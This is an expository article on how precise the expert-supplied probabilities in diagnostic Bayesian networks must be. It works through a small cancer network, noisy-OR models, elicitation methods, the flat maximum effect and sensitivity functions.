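# How Precise Must an Expert System's Probabilities Be? Noise, Sensitivity and the Returns to Further Elicitation in Bayesian Networks

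## Bayesian networks and the numbers experts supply

A Bayesian network, called a belief network in older papers, models an uncertain subject such as liver disease or machine failure. It consists of a graph, whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, and a set of probabilities, which specify how strong each dependence is. Doctors and engineers use these networks mostly for diagnosis. They enter what they can observe, such as symptoms and test results, and a program computes the probability of each disease or fault they cannot observe.

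The graph is usually the easier part to build. The network also needs hundreds or thousands of probabilities, and patient records and medical journals usually contain only some of them. A journal article often reports how many patients with a disease have a symptom, but not how many people without the disease have it. So the builders ask an expert. An oncologist might answer "about 0.8" and, when pressed, be fairly sure only that the true figure is between 0.6 and 0.9. Does that uncertainty change the diagnosis, and is reducing it worth another hour of her time?

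### Five variables and eleven numbers

*Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) uses a small fictitious example of a patient with a primary tumour. The network has five yes-or-no variables. If the cancer has spread (metastatic cancer), a brain tumour and a raised level of calcium in the blood are both more likely. Either of these can cause a coma within three years, and a brain tumour can also cause severe headaches. Each of these influences is an arrow in the graph, and the variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the variable at its head.

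For every variable, the expert supplies a probability given each combination of its parents' values. These probabilities are the network's parameters. Each parameter has a plausible interval, the range in which the expert is fairly sure the true value lies.

| Parameter: the probability of ... | Value | Plausible interval |
|---|---|---|
| metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.10–0.35 |
| brain tumour, with metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.05–0.50 |
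| brain tumour, without metastatic cancer | 0.05 | 0–0.25 |
| raised calcium, with metastatic cancer | 0.80 | 0.75–0.85 |
| raised calcium, without metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.15–0.30 |
| coma, with brain tumour and raised calcium | 0.80 | 0.60–0.90 |
| coma, with raised calcium only | 0.80 | 0.75–0.85 |
| coma, with brain tumour only | 0.80 | 0.65–0.85 |
| coma, with neither | 0.05 | 0–0.10 |
| severe headaches, with brain tumour | 0.80 | 0.65–0.90 |
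| severe headaches, without brain tumour | 0.60 | 0.45–0.70 |

Five of the eleven values are 0.80, but the intervals around them differ a good deal. The oncologist's "about 0.8" is the probability of coma in a patient with both a brain tumour and raised calcium.

Eleven numbers are enough to determine the probability of every combination of the five yes-or-no variables. For example, the probability that a patient has metastatic cancer, no brain tumour, raised calcium, a coma and severe headaches is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.06. There are 32 such combinations, so without the graph the expert would have to supply 31 probabilities (the last follows from the others). The graph reduces this number by leaving out arrows between some variables. No arrow runs from metastatic cancer to coma, for instance, because in this model the cancer affects coma only through the tumour and the calcium.

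The prior probability of coma, meaning its probability before anyone has examined the patient, is 0.32. A patient with metastatic cancer has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of having neither a brain tumour nor raised calcium, so the probability of coma is 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.68. Without metastatic cancer, the chance of having neither is 0.76, so the probability of coma is 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.23. The prior is the average of these two figures, weighted by the probabilities of having and not having metastatic cancer, 0.2 and 0.8.

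Diagnosis reasons from effects to causes, against the direction of the arrows. Suppose a patient reports severe headaches, and the doctor wants the posterior probability of a brain tumour, which is its probability given that finding. The prior probability of a brain tumour is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. Patients with both a tumour and headaches make up 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 of all patients, and those with headaches but no tumour make up 0.92 × 0.6 = 0.552. The posterior is therefore 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.552) = 0.104. The headaches raise the probability only from 8% to about 10%, because they occur in 60% of patients without a tumour, compared with 80% of patients with one.

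As for the oncologist's 0.8, only 4% of patients have both a tumour and raised calcium. Moving her number all the way from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore moves the prior probability of coma only from 0.312 to 0.324, and another hour of her time would buy next to nothing. Other parameters are less forgiving. If the probability of a brain tumour without metastatic cancer runs over its own interval, from 0 to 0.25, the posterior for the patient with headaches goes from 0.05 to 0.30. (The formula that traces such a movement is a sensitivity function.)

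### Odds, log-odds and the weight of a finding

Bayes' rule, the theorem behind the diagnostic calculation, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For the headaches it is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. The prior odds of a brain tumour are 0.08/0.92 = 0.087, so the posterior odds are 0.116. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.104 again.

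Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The log-odds of p, here to base 10, are log₁₀[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.6 for 0.8, and about 2 for 0.99. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the evidence weight of the finding. Headaches have a weight of 0.12 in favour of a brain tumour, and their absence has a weight of log₁₀(0.2/0.4), or −0.30, which is evidence against one. When several findings are independent given the disease, their weights add up, and so do the errors in those weights.

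Log-odds are also a fairer scale for measuring how wrong a parameter is. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, argues that people's vagueness about probabilities is more nearly uniform in log-odds than in the probabilities themselves. An error of 0.1 is modest for a probability of 0.5, but it can double a probability of 0.1 or reduce it to 0. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 need particular care because their log-odds are infinite and no finite amount of evidence can shift them. An expert who says 0 when she means 0.01 therefore makes a very large error, even though the two numbers differ by only 0.01.

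### Fewer numbers: the noisy-OR

Most of the elicitation work goes into variables with several parents. A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ parameters, so each additional parent doubles the number. Drużdżel remarks in the lecture slides *"Canonical" Models* that ten to fifteen parents are not uncommon, which would mean between 1,024 and 32,768 parameters for a single variable, too many to elicit from an expert.

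The usual way out is the noisy-OR. It treats each cause that is present as having its own independent chance of producing the effect, so the effect fails to appear only if every one of them fails. The chance that a given cause succeeds is its link probability. Since no model lists every cause, one further number, the leak, stands for all the rest: it is the probability of the effect when every listed cause is absent. With one factor for each cause present, the formula is:

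P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − link₁) × (1 − link₂) × ...

That takes n + 1 numbers, eleven for ten parents in place of 1,024.

Henrion compared the noisy-OR with a plant pathologist's complete answers for a network on root disorders of apple trees. Late-season growth in the trees has three causes, including a warm autumn and late pruning. The pathologist put the probability of such growth at 0.1 with no cause present, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone, 0.8 after late pruning alone and 0.9 after both. The leak of 0.1 must first be removed from the single-cause answers, which leaves links of 0.56 and 0.78. The noisy-OR then gives 0.91 for both causes together, compared with the pathologist's 0.9. For another variable, loss of fine root hairs, an extended noisy-OR needed 5 numbers instead of 18, and its results differed from the pathologist's direct answers by at most 0.15.

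The noisy-OR's assumption that causes act independently can fail. In the cancer network, the probability of coma is 0.80 given a brain tumour, raised calcium or both, whereas a noisy-OR would give 0.96 for both. The builder therefore has to ask the expert whether the causes interact. *Knowledge Acquisition from Human Experts for Building Bayesian Network Models* (Oniśko, 2007) describes doing this for Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for diagnosing liver disorders. One question concerned two patients taking medicines that can harm the liver, one of whom drinks heavily. If the drinker's chance of being affected by the medicines is markedly different, the causes interact and the noisy-OR is wrong for that variable. The expert accepted the noisy-OR for 25 variables.

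Links and leaks also determine how strongly a finding counts as evidence. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, work this out for a single disease and a single finding. If the finding is present, its evidence weight is log₁₀{[leak + link × (1 − leak)] / leak}. If it is absent, the weight is log₁₀(1 − link), which does not depend on the leak. With a link of 0.8, the presence of the finding multiplies the odds of the disease by about 80 if the leak is 0.01, but by only about 16 if the leak is 0.05. A difference of four percentage points, which sounds negligible in an interview, cuts the likelihood ratio to a fifth. Leaks are also among the numbers that experts find hardest to supply. Oniśko's expert preferred to leave them until the end, and tended to answer for hospital patients when the question was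 about the general population.

Even with such shortcuts, a large network still needs many probabilities. In *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013) built a network of 448 variables on diseases of the liver and bile ducts from an existing medical knowledge base. They used a version of the noisy-OR for graded variables (absent, mild, moderate, severe) and took the strengths of the links from the knowledge base's frequency scores, but still had to assess more than 560 prior and leak probabilities.

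### Getting the numbers out of an expert

Elicitation means obtaining parameters by questioning an expert. The simplest tool is a probability scale, a line from 0 to 100% with a few marked points, on which the expert puts a cross. Frequency questions are more concrete. For example, the expert imagines a hundred patients with metastatic cancer and says how many have raised calcium. In Warsaw, Oniśko asked the liver specialist to picture a tram with a hundred people in it and say how many abused alcohol, and the specialist found this easy to follow.

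In a reference lottery, the expert chooses between two bets instead of stating a number. One pays $10,000 if a particular patient with metastatic cancer has raised calcium, and $1 if not. The other pays $10,000 with a known probability p, and $1 otherwise. The interviewer adjusts p until the expert no longer cares which bet she gets, and that p is her probability that the patient has raised calcium. Because both bets offer the same prizes, her taste for risk should not distort the answer much.

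Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, tried a bare scale, frequency questions and lotteries with two oncologists, for a model of cancer of the oesophagus that needed almost 3,000 probabilities. When several answers went on one scale, the oncologists tended to space their marks to look good. The frequency questions failed because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and neither doctor could picture a hundred patients with the same unusual tumour. The lotteries often described rare or unethical situations, but the main problem was time, since 3,000 lotteries at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

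After more than a year of this, on and off, the team designed a faster method. They wrote each probability as a short question in ordinary language, beside a scale marked with both words ("improbable", "fifty-fifty", "expected") and percentages. The oncologists then gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, and finished the thousand or so for the main part of the model in two months of fortnightly interviews. The team treated the answers as rough first estimates, to refine later where it mattered. The liver specialist in Warsaw was slower, giving 370 probabilities in about ten hours and 189 noisy-OR parameters in about four.

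Faster elicitation methods may be less accurate, but the evidence is thin. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, reviewed the methods and knew of no systematic experiment comparing them for networks. Some researchers doubt that lotteries are as accurate, or scales as inaccurate, as their reputations suggest.

### Four kinds of error

Random noise is error with no preferred direction. An expert who says 0.8 on Monday might have said 0.75 or 0.85 on Tuesday. Henrion and colleagues simulate this error by converting a parameter to base-10 log-odds, adding normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and converting back. This is symmetric noise of size σ. At σ = 0.5, a parameter of 0.8 ends up between 0.56 and 0.93 about two-thirds of the time.

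Systematic bias pushes many answers the same way. Overconfident experts give probabilities too close to 0 and 1, and underconfident ones stay too near the middle. Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) simulate both in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*. Misunderstanding the question can cause larger errors. Oniśko's expert first gave 0.8 as the probability that a man under 30 has functional hyperbilirubinemia, a liver condition, because she had hospital patients in mind. She changed it to 0.1 for the general population, a shift of 1.56 in log-odds. Bias also accumulates faster than noise. If sixteen independent findings each carry an error of 0.1 in evidence weight, and all the errors favour the same disease, the total error is 1.6. If the errors are instead random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they partly cancel and their sum has a standard deviation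 of only 0.4.

Rounding is the most visible error. Van der Gaag's oncologists rounded most of their answers to the nearest 5%, and Henrion's pathologist mostly chose from a list of thirteen values. This hardly matters in the middle of the scale, where rounding 0.52 to 0.50 shifts the log-odds by 0.03, but rounding 0.02 to 0 makes an unlikely event impossible.

The last kind, the honest interval, is barely an error. The oncologist who says "0.8, but anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9" has described her knowledge correctly, but the builder loses part of it by entering only 0.8. In log-odds, her interval extends 0.43 below her answer and 0.35 above it. Symmetric noise has about the same spread with σ = 0.24 if "fairly sure" means that the interval contains the true value nine times in ten, and with σ = 0.4 if it means two times in three. Coupé and colleagues point out that experts seldom specify which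 they mean, and advise builders to ask for intervals that are too wide rather than too narrow.

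## The flat maximum

An error in a network's parameters matters to a doctor only if it leads her to a worse decision, and that decision may be only slightly worse. Suppose someone has to choose a point on a continuous scale, such as a probability to report or a cutoff above which to operate. One point has the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The maximum is flat if the expected value stays close to its highest level across a wide region around that point.

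Part of this follows from calculus. At the maximum of a smooth payoff curve the slope is zero, so a small error reduces the payoff by an amount proportional to the square of the error, and halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The curve can still fall steeply on either side of the maximum. The flat maximum is the further claim that in typical decisions even large errors reduce the payoff only a little. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, set out the general case and remarked that analysts had already rediscovered it perhaps a dozen times, with dismay. They were writing for psychologists who paid volunteers to judge sights and sounds and relied on the payments to keep the answers near the optimum. They did not say how flat a maximum must be to qualify, because nobody had yet measured how people behave when the payoffs hardly vary.

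### Reporting a probability

Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability p, and reports the probability r. The quadratic scoring rule pays her 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Her expected payoff is therefore

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the expert reports, and it is zero when r = p. The rule is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that her expected score is highest when she reports her true belief. Any other report lowers her expected score by (r − p)². If her belief is 0.7, she can expect a score of 0.79 for reporting it. Reporting 0.6 lowers that by 0.01, to 0.78, and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.04.

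For any fixed report, the expected payoff plotted against p is a straight line. This line touches the curve of best attainable payoffs where p equals the report and lies below it everywhere else. The loss is the gap between the two. Because the curve is smooth, the gap widens slowly near the point of contact, so a report that is right for a belief of 0.6 is nearly as good for a belief of 0.7. Other smooth proper scoring rules have the same property, although their curves may bend more sharply.

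Von Winterfeldt and Edwards extend the argument from reports to actions. If every action is the best one for some range of probabilities, choosing an action amounts to reporting that the probability lies in its range. When there are many closely spaced actions, such as doses of a drug, picking a neighbour of the best one loses about as little as reporting a neighbouring probability. They add that errors lose least when a person is most uncertain, which is not true of the quadratic rule, where the loss is (r − p)² whatever the value of p.

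Scoring rules are therefore a weak way to make experts careful. If an expert can earn up to $10 for each answer, saying 0.6 when she believes 0.7 costs her an average of ten cents. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards saw little point in paying people by such rules to improve their estimates, except as a way to explain what a probability estimate means.

### Acting on a cutoff

Most diagnostic decisions offer only a few actions, and the doctor switches from one to another when the probability of disease passes some cutoff. In the version by von Winterfeldt and Edwards, an observer says which of two lights is brighter, and receives one of four payoffs:

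| | First light is brighter | Second light is brighter |
|---|---|---|
| Observer answers "first" | a | c |
| Observer answers "second" | b | d |

Let p be the observer's probability that the first light is brighter. Answering "first" has an expected payoff of pa + (1 − p)c, and answering "second" has one of pb + (1 − p)d. The two are equal at the best cutoff,

t* = (d − c) / (a + d − b − c)

The observer should answer "first" when p is above t* and "second" when p is below it. The quantity U = a + d − b − c is the loss from wrongly answering "second" plus the loss from wrongly answering "first". The better answer beats the worse one by U times the distance between p and t*.

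Now suppose the observer uses a different cutoff, t. Her answers change only in the cases where p lies between t and t*. In those cases the loss rises steadily from zero at t* to U × |t − t*| at t. If her probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is the area of a triangle with base |t − t*| and height U × |t − t*|:

average loss = ½U(t − t*)²

A slightly wrong cutoff thus changes few answers, and the answers it changes were close calls anyway.

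In their symmetric example, a correct answer earns 1 cent and an error earns nothing. The best cutoff is ½, which earns 0.75 cents on average. A cutoff of ¼ or ¾ loses (¼)² = 0.0625 cents, or about 8% of the maximum, and any cutoff between them loses less. Drawing a new cutoff at random from the whole range before each answer would lose only 11%. In their second example, a correct answer earns 1.5 cents for "first" and 0.5 cents for "second", and either error loses 0.5 cents. The best cutoff is ⅓, and an observer who ignores the asymmetry and uses ½ loses about 6%.

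### What the percentages leave out

These percentages depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Suppose that in the symmetric example an error costs 1 cent instead of earning nothing. The best cutoff is still ½, and an observer who uses ¼ gives the same answers as before. But the maximum is now 0.50 cents and the loss is 0.125 cents, so the loss rises from 8% to 25% of the maximum. Payoffs of ½ and −½ also give 25%, so the doubled stakes are not the reason. Adding a constant to every payoff can make the percentage almost anything, although multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

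The loss is more meaningful when compared with the advantage over someone who knows nothing. An observer who tosses a coin is right half the time, and one who uses the best cutoff is right 75% of the time. A cutoff of ¼ lowers this to 68.75%, losing a quarter of the advantage over the coin. Similarly, under the quadratic scoring rule, always saying 0.5 earns a score of 0.75 without any knowledge. An expert who believes 0.7 but says 0.6 loses 0.01, which is 1% of the total score but a quarter of the 0.04 her knowledge could add. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards were aware of the problem and suggested rescaling the loss in this way. On that scale, their maxima are still flat near the top, but much less flat than the 8% suggests.

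### A constant error in a network

The cutoff formula applies to Bayesian networks. Suppose a network overstates the log-odds of a disease by the same amount for every patient. A prior that is too high does this, because it multiplies every patient's posterior odds by the same factor. A doctor who acts when the network's posterior exceeds ½ then makes the same decisions as one with correct posteriors and a lower cutoff. If the network triples the odds, it shows ½ for a patient whose correct odds are 1 to 3, so the doctor's effective cutoff is ¼.

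The table below applies the loss formula to a doctor who scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. It assumes that the correct posteriors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Network multiplies the odds by | Error in log-odds | Effective cutoff | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 72.2% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 68.8% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 63.9% |
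| 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 58.3% |

Doubling the odds reduces her correct decisions by about 3 in 100. Multiplying them by ten reduces them by almost 17 in 100, which is two-thirds of her advantage over a coin flip. Her accuracy therefore stays close to its maximum for errors of a factor of two, but is well below it by a factor of ten.

An error in the parameter of a single finding is the same for every patient who has that finding and affects only those patients. Random errors that differ from patient to patient act like a cutoff that varies between patients, and the expected loss is the average of the losses at those cutoffs. Many of those cutoffs are close to the best one and add almost no loss.

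The flatness of the maximum also depends on how the posteriors are spread. Many patients have posteriors near 0 or 1, and a moderate shift in the cutoff doesn't change what the doctor does for them. If most of a network's posteriors are like this, its maximum is even flatter than the one in the table. But if every patient had a correct posterior of 0.3, moving the cutoff from ½ to ¼ would reverse every decision, and the share of correct decisions would drop from 70% to 30%.

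### Posteriors that move while decisions stay put

The posterior can change substantially even when the expected value is flat. In the cancer network, varying one parameter over its plausible interval moved the posterior probability of a brain tumour, in a patient with headaches, from 0.05 to 0.30. If the doctor begins treatment only above 0.5, this change does not affect her decision. If she orders a scan above 0.10, it can, and the expected loss then depends on how far the correct posterior is from 0.10. The expected loss from failing to scan a patient is only 0.004 × U if the correct posterior is 0.104, but fifty times as large if it is 0.30.

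Von Winterfeldt and Edwards describe the same divergence in experiments on hearing. An observer listens for a faint tone in noise, and the psychologist estimates from her answers how well she can tell the tone from the noise. If her cutoff for reporting a tone drifts from trial to trial, the estimate comes out too low. Drift that lowers the estimate by 30%, for instance from 2.0 to 1.4 on the usual scale, reduces her earnings by less than 10%, so she has little reason to hold her cutoff steady.

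Whether an error is serious therefore depends on what people use the posterior for. A doctor with a fixed cutoff can tolerate large changes in the posterior, but one who passes it on to a colleague, or who hasn't yet decided how much weight to give the treatment's side effects, needs it to be about right. The choice of measure in an experiment matters for the same reason. The average probability given to the true disease changes whenever the posterior does, but the number of correct diagnoses changes only when a different disease becomes the most probable.

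### The smallest change that alters the best action

One can ask how large an error in a probability must be to change the best action, rather than how much loss the error causes. Operations researchers studied this question well before medical Bayesian networks existed. In *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, Isaacs (1963) derived a formula for how sensitive a decision is to the probabilities behind it, and suggested a way of choosing when the sensitivity is high. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in a paper with the same main title, outlined six ways to help a decision maker who is not satisfied with her own probabilities. They examined in detail the method of finding the smallest change in her probabilities that would make another action the best.

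With two possible states, the smallest shift that could change the decision is the distance from the probability to the cutoff. If a doctor gives a disease a probability of 0.6 and the cutoff is 0.5, her decision stands unless she is wrong by more than 0.1. With several diseases, the probabilities can shift in many combinations, and the paper gives an iterative algorithm for finding the smallest shift that would change the decision.

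This distance can make a decision look more fragile than it is, because the other action is only negligibly better just beyond the cutoff. *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* (1969) therefore measures how far the probabilities must move before switching would gain some fixed amount. In the example, suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and an error 0, and we ignore gains below 0.1. The doctor's action is best until the probability falls to 0.5, but switching gains 0.1 only once it falls to 0.45, so her margin for error is 0.15 instead of 0.1.

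### Linear prediction models

Psychologists found a similar flatness in formulas for predicting things like exam results. These formulas are usually linear, meaning that they multiply each predictor by a weight and add the products. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a linear model proper if its weights are chosen to predict best, as in regression, and improper if they come from intuition, a rule such as equal weighting, or chance.

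A Bayesian network can be a model of this kind, because the evidence weights of independent findings add up. An expert who misjudges a parameter gives one of the findings the wrong weight.

Dawes and Corrigan had generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five prediction problems. They fixed only the signs of the weights, so that better test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes. The regression column is for cases not used to fit the weights.

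| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
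| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the three problems about students, equal weights predicted new cases better than regression did. Regression weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample used to estimate them, and Dawes reports that they need about 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal weights. Regression did much better on the psychiatric diagnoses, which came from a sample of 861 patients, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

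Dawes attributes the overall pattern to a flat maximum, a term he takes from von Winterfeldt and Edwards. If X and Y are uncorrelated predictors on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) shows that, for uncorrelated predictors, a weight can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1 while losing no more than 1% of the variance. The weight is then at most 0.1 from the middle of that range, and 0.1 squared is 0.01. The same arithmetic applies to reporting a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7.

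The weights matter even less when the predictors are correlated. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) derives a lower limit for the correlation between an equally weighted sum and any other sum without negative weights. The limit is the lowest average correlation that any predictor has with the full set, counting its correlation of 1 with itself. For ten predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the limit is 0.91.

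All of this assumes that the signs are right. If an expert counts a finding as evidence for a disease when it is evidence against it, the flat maximum does not protect against that error.

### A curse or a convenience?

Many researchers regarded the flatness as a nuisance and called it a "curse of insensitivity". If very different weights predict equally well, a model's good predictions are weak evidence that its weights are correct.

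In an example from Dawes, psychologists fitted linear models to experts' judgments and found that the models usually predicted outcomes better than the experts did. The accepted explanation was that a model captured the expert's underlying policy and left out her inconsistency. But random weights with the right signs did about as well on average as the fitted weights, so the result gave no reason to think that the experts' weights were especially good. Similarly, a network's success at diagnosis does not show that its parameters are accurate.

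Lovie and Lovie (1986), in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction*, take the opposite view, that if several models predict about equally well, an organisation can choose the one that is cheapest to develop or easiest to use. They apply this to credit scoring and the prediction of sudden infant death. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* (1992) tested the idea on ten credit unions in the south-eastern United States, each with its own scoring model. The researchers averaged the weights from five of the models into one generic formula and tried it on the other five credit unions. In every case its performance was very close to that of the tailor-made model. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, likewise holds that the nature of credit scoring pushes practitioners towards simple techniques.

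Hand adds that fine-tuning can be wasted even when it improves a model, because the population changes. In data on 92,258 loans from a British bank, the error rate of a fixed classification rule rose over the years, and on part of the data the early advantage of a more elaborate rule over a simple linear one gradually disappeared.

Hand's evidence also shows how easily a summary can exaggerate flatness. On ten data sets, he compared a simple linear method and the best published method with the crude rule of assigning every case to the largest class. The linear method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over that rule on every data set. On one set of image data it achieved 91%, yet it misclassified 8.3% of cases and the best method only 1.4%. Whether that difference matters depends on how serious the errors are.

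The two sides want different things from a model. Because the maximum is flat, a clinic that only needs good decisions can do less elicitation. But a researcher who wants to know how common a symptom is among patients with a disease cannot find out by checking whether the network's diagnoses are right.

### Where the maximum is not flat

Very high stakes are the plainest exception. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards point out that losing 1% of the value of a billion-dollar decision means losing ten million dollars. Small errors matter even more when the stakes depend on a rare event, because the best cutoff is then close to zero, where a small absolute error is a large relative one. Suppose that missing a disease is a thousand times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so that treatment is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.001. A patient's correct probability is 0.005, but the network gives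 0.0005. The quadratic scoring rule's penalty for this error is only 0.00002. But the doctor sends the patient home, with an expected loss of 5 (counting the treatment of one healthy patient as 1), compared with about 1 for treating. If an expert had rounded the disease's prior down to zero, the doctor would send every patient home, whatever the findings.

The choice of scoring rule can also remove the flatness. The logarithmic rule scores an expert by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Near the middle of the scale, it behaves much like the quadratic rule. With base-10 logarithms, reporting 0.6 for a belief of 0.7 lowers her expected score by 0.009. Near the ends, it is much stricter than the quadratic rule. Reporting 0.001 for a belief of 0.01 lowers her expected score by 0.006, about two-thirds as much as the error in the middle. Under the quadratic rule, the same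 report lowers it by 0.00008, less than a hundredth of that rule's loss for the error in the middle. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0 for an event that she thinks possible makes her expected loss infinite, even if she gives it only one chance in a million.

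## How far one wrong number can move a diagnosis

A wrong parameter misleads a doctor only by changing the posterior. The posterior depends on any single parameter through a simple formula, which can be found with a few runs of the network. Without the formula, measuring how far the posterior moves would mean changing each parameter in turn and rerunning the network, which would take thousands of runs even for a small network.

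### The sensitivity function

In the cancer network, let x be the probability of a brain tumour in a patient without metastatic cancer. The expert's value is 0.05, with a plausible interval from 0 to 0.25. If the other parameters stay fixed, the prior probability of a brain tumour is

P(tumour) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.04 + 0.8x

which is a straight line in x. The same is true of any prior probability and any parameter. The probability of one complete combination of values is a product of one number from each variable's table, so it contains x once, or 1 − x once, or neither. A prior probability is a sum of such products, and a sum of straight lines is a straight line.

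A posterior is one of these sums divided by another. For the patient with severe headaches, the earlier calculation still applies, with 0.04 + 0.8x in place of the prior of 0.08:

P(tumour | headaches) = 0.8(0.04 + 0.8x) / [0.8(0.04 + 0.8x) + 0.6(0.96 − 0.8x)] = (0.032 + 0.64x) / (0.608 + 0.16x)

This gives the familiar 0.104 when x is 0.05, and 0.053 and 0.296 at the two ends of the interval.

Coupé and van der Gaag, in *Practicable Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Belief Networks*, prove that every posterior, as a function of a single parameter x, has the form (ax + b)/(cx + d), where the four constants depend on the other parameters and on the findings. The graph of this sensitivity function is a straight line or part of a hyperbola, so the posterior never changes direction as x increases, and its values at the two ends of a plausible interval for x give its full range. Three runs of the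 network are enough to find the constants for one parameter. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, describe a method that finds them for all the parameters together, with little more computation than one ordinary run.

The probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1, so changing one means changing at least one other. If a yes-or-no variable has one probability set to x, the other becomes 1 − x. For a variable with more values, analysts usually scale the other probabilities by a common factor, which keeps their ratios the same. If three values have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first rises to 0.8, the other two fall to 0.15 and 0.05. Under this rule, an outcome that the expert considered impossible stays impossible unless the analyst changes its probability directly.

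### Parameters that cannot matter

Six of the eleven parameters in the cancer network have no effect on the posterior for the patient with headaches. They concern calcium and coma, neither of which the doctor has observed. In general, a variable's parameters can affect a diagnosis only if the variable is the diagnosis itself, has been observed, or directly or indirectly influences the diagnosis or something observed.

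Findings can change which parameters affect a diagnosis. If the patient falls into a coma, the coma and calcium parameters begin to affect the posterior probability of a brain tumour. If a scan rules out metastatic cancer, that posterior no longer depends on the prior probability of metastatic cancer or on the probability of a brain tumour in patients who have metastatic cancer.

Coupé and van der Gaag count the variables in ALARM, a medical network of 37 variables, whose parameters can affect the probability of left ventricular failure. There are only 2 when there are no findings, 17 after five particular findings, and 10 after a sixth. Findings from real patients usually make many parameters relevant. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013) examines the part of the Dutch oesophageal cancer network that determines the stage of the cancer.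 Only 206 of that part's 932 parameters affected the stage when there were no findings. When the findings of 156 patients were entered one patient at a time, the number varied and was as high as 826.

### Slopes and flip points

The sensitivity value of a parameter is the steepness of its sensitivity function at the expert's value, ignoring the sign. For the function (ax + b)/(cx + d), it is

|ad − bc| / (cx + d)²

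For x in the cancer network, this is 0.384/0.616² = 1.01, so an error of 0.01 in x moves the posterior by about 0.01. The table gives the same calculation for all five relevant parameters. The last column gives the value at which each parameter would change the doctor's advice, if she advises treatment when the posterior is above 0.2.

| Parameter: the probability of ... | Value | Plausible interval | Sensitivity value | Range of the posterior | Advice flips at |
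|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.10–0.35 | 0.19 | 0.085–0.132 | 0.72 |
| brain tumour, with metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.05–0.50 | 0.25 | 0.066–0.178 | 0.59 |
| brain tumour, without metastatic cancer | 0.05 | 0–0.25 | 1.01 | 0.053–0.296 | 0.147 |
| headaches, with brain tumour | 0.80 | 0.65–0.90 | 0.12 | 0.086–0.115 | never |
| headaches, without brain tumour | 0.60 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.16 | 0.090–0.134 | 0.28 |

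Only x has a flip point inside its plausible interval, so any one of the other four could be as wrong as the expert thinks possible without changing the advice.

A sensitivity value does not reflect how uncertain the expert is. Coupé and colleagues compare two parameters that affect the prior probability of coma. Moving the probability of raised calcium, given metastatic cancer, from 0 to 1 changes the probability of coma by about 0.12. Doing the same with the probability of a brain tumour changes it by only about 0.03. But the expert is fairly sure about calcium (0.75 to 0.85) and unsure about the tumour (0.05 to 0.50). Within those intervals, the tumour parameter has a slightly larger effect, changing the probability of coma by 0.0135, compared with 0.012 for the calcium parameter.

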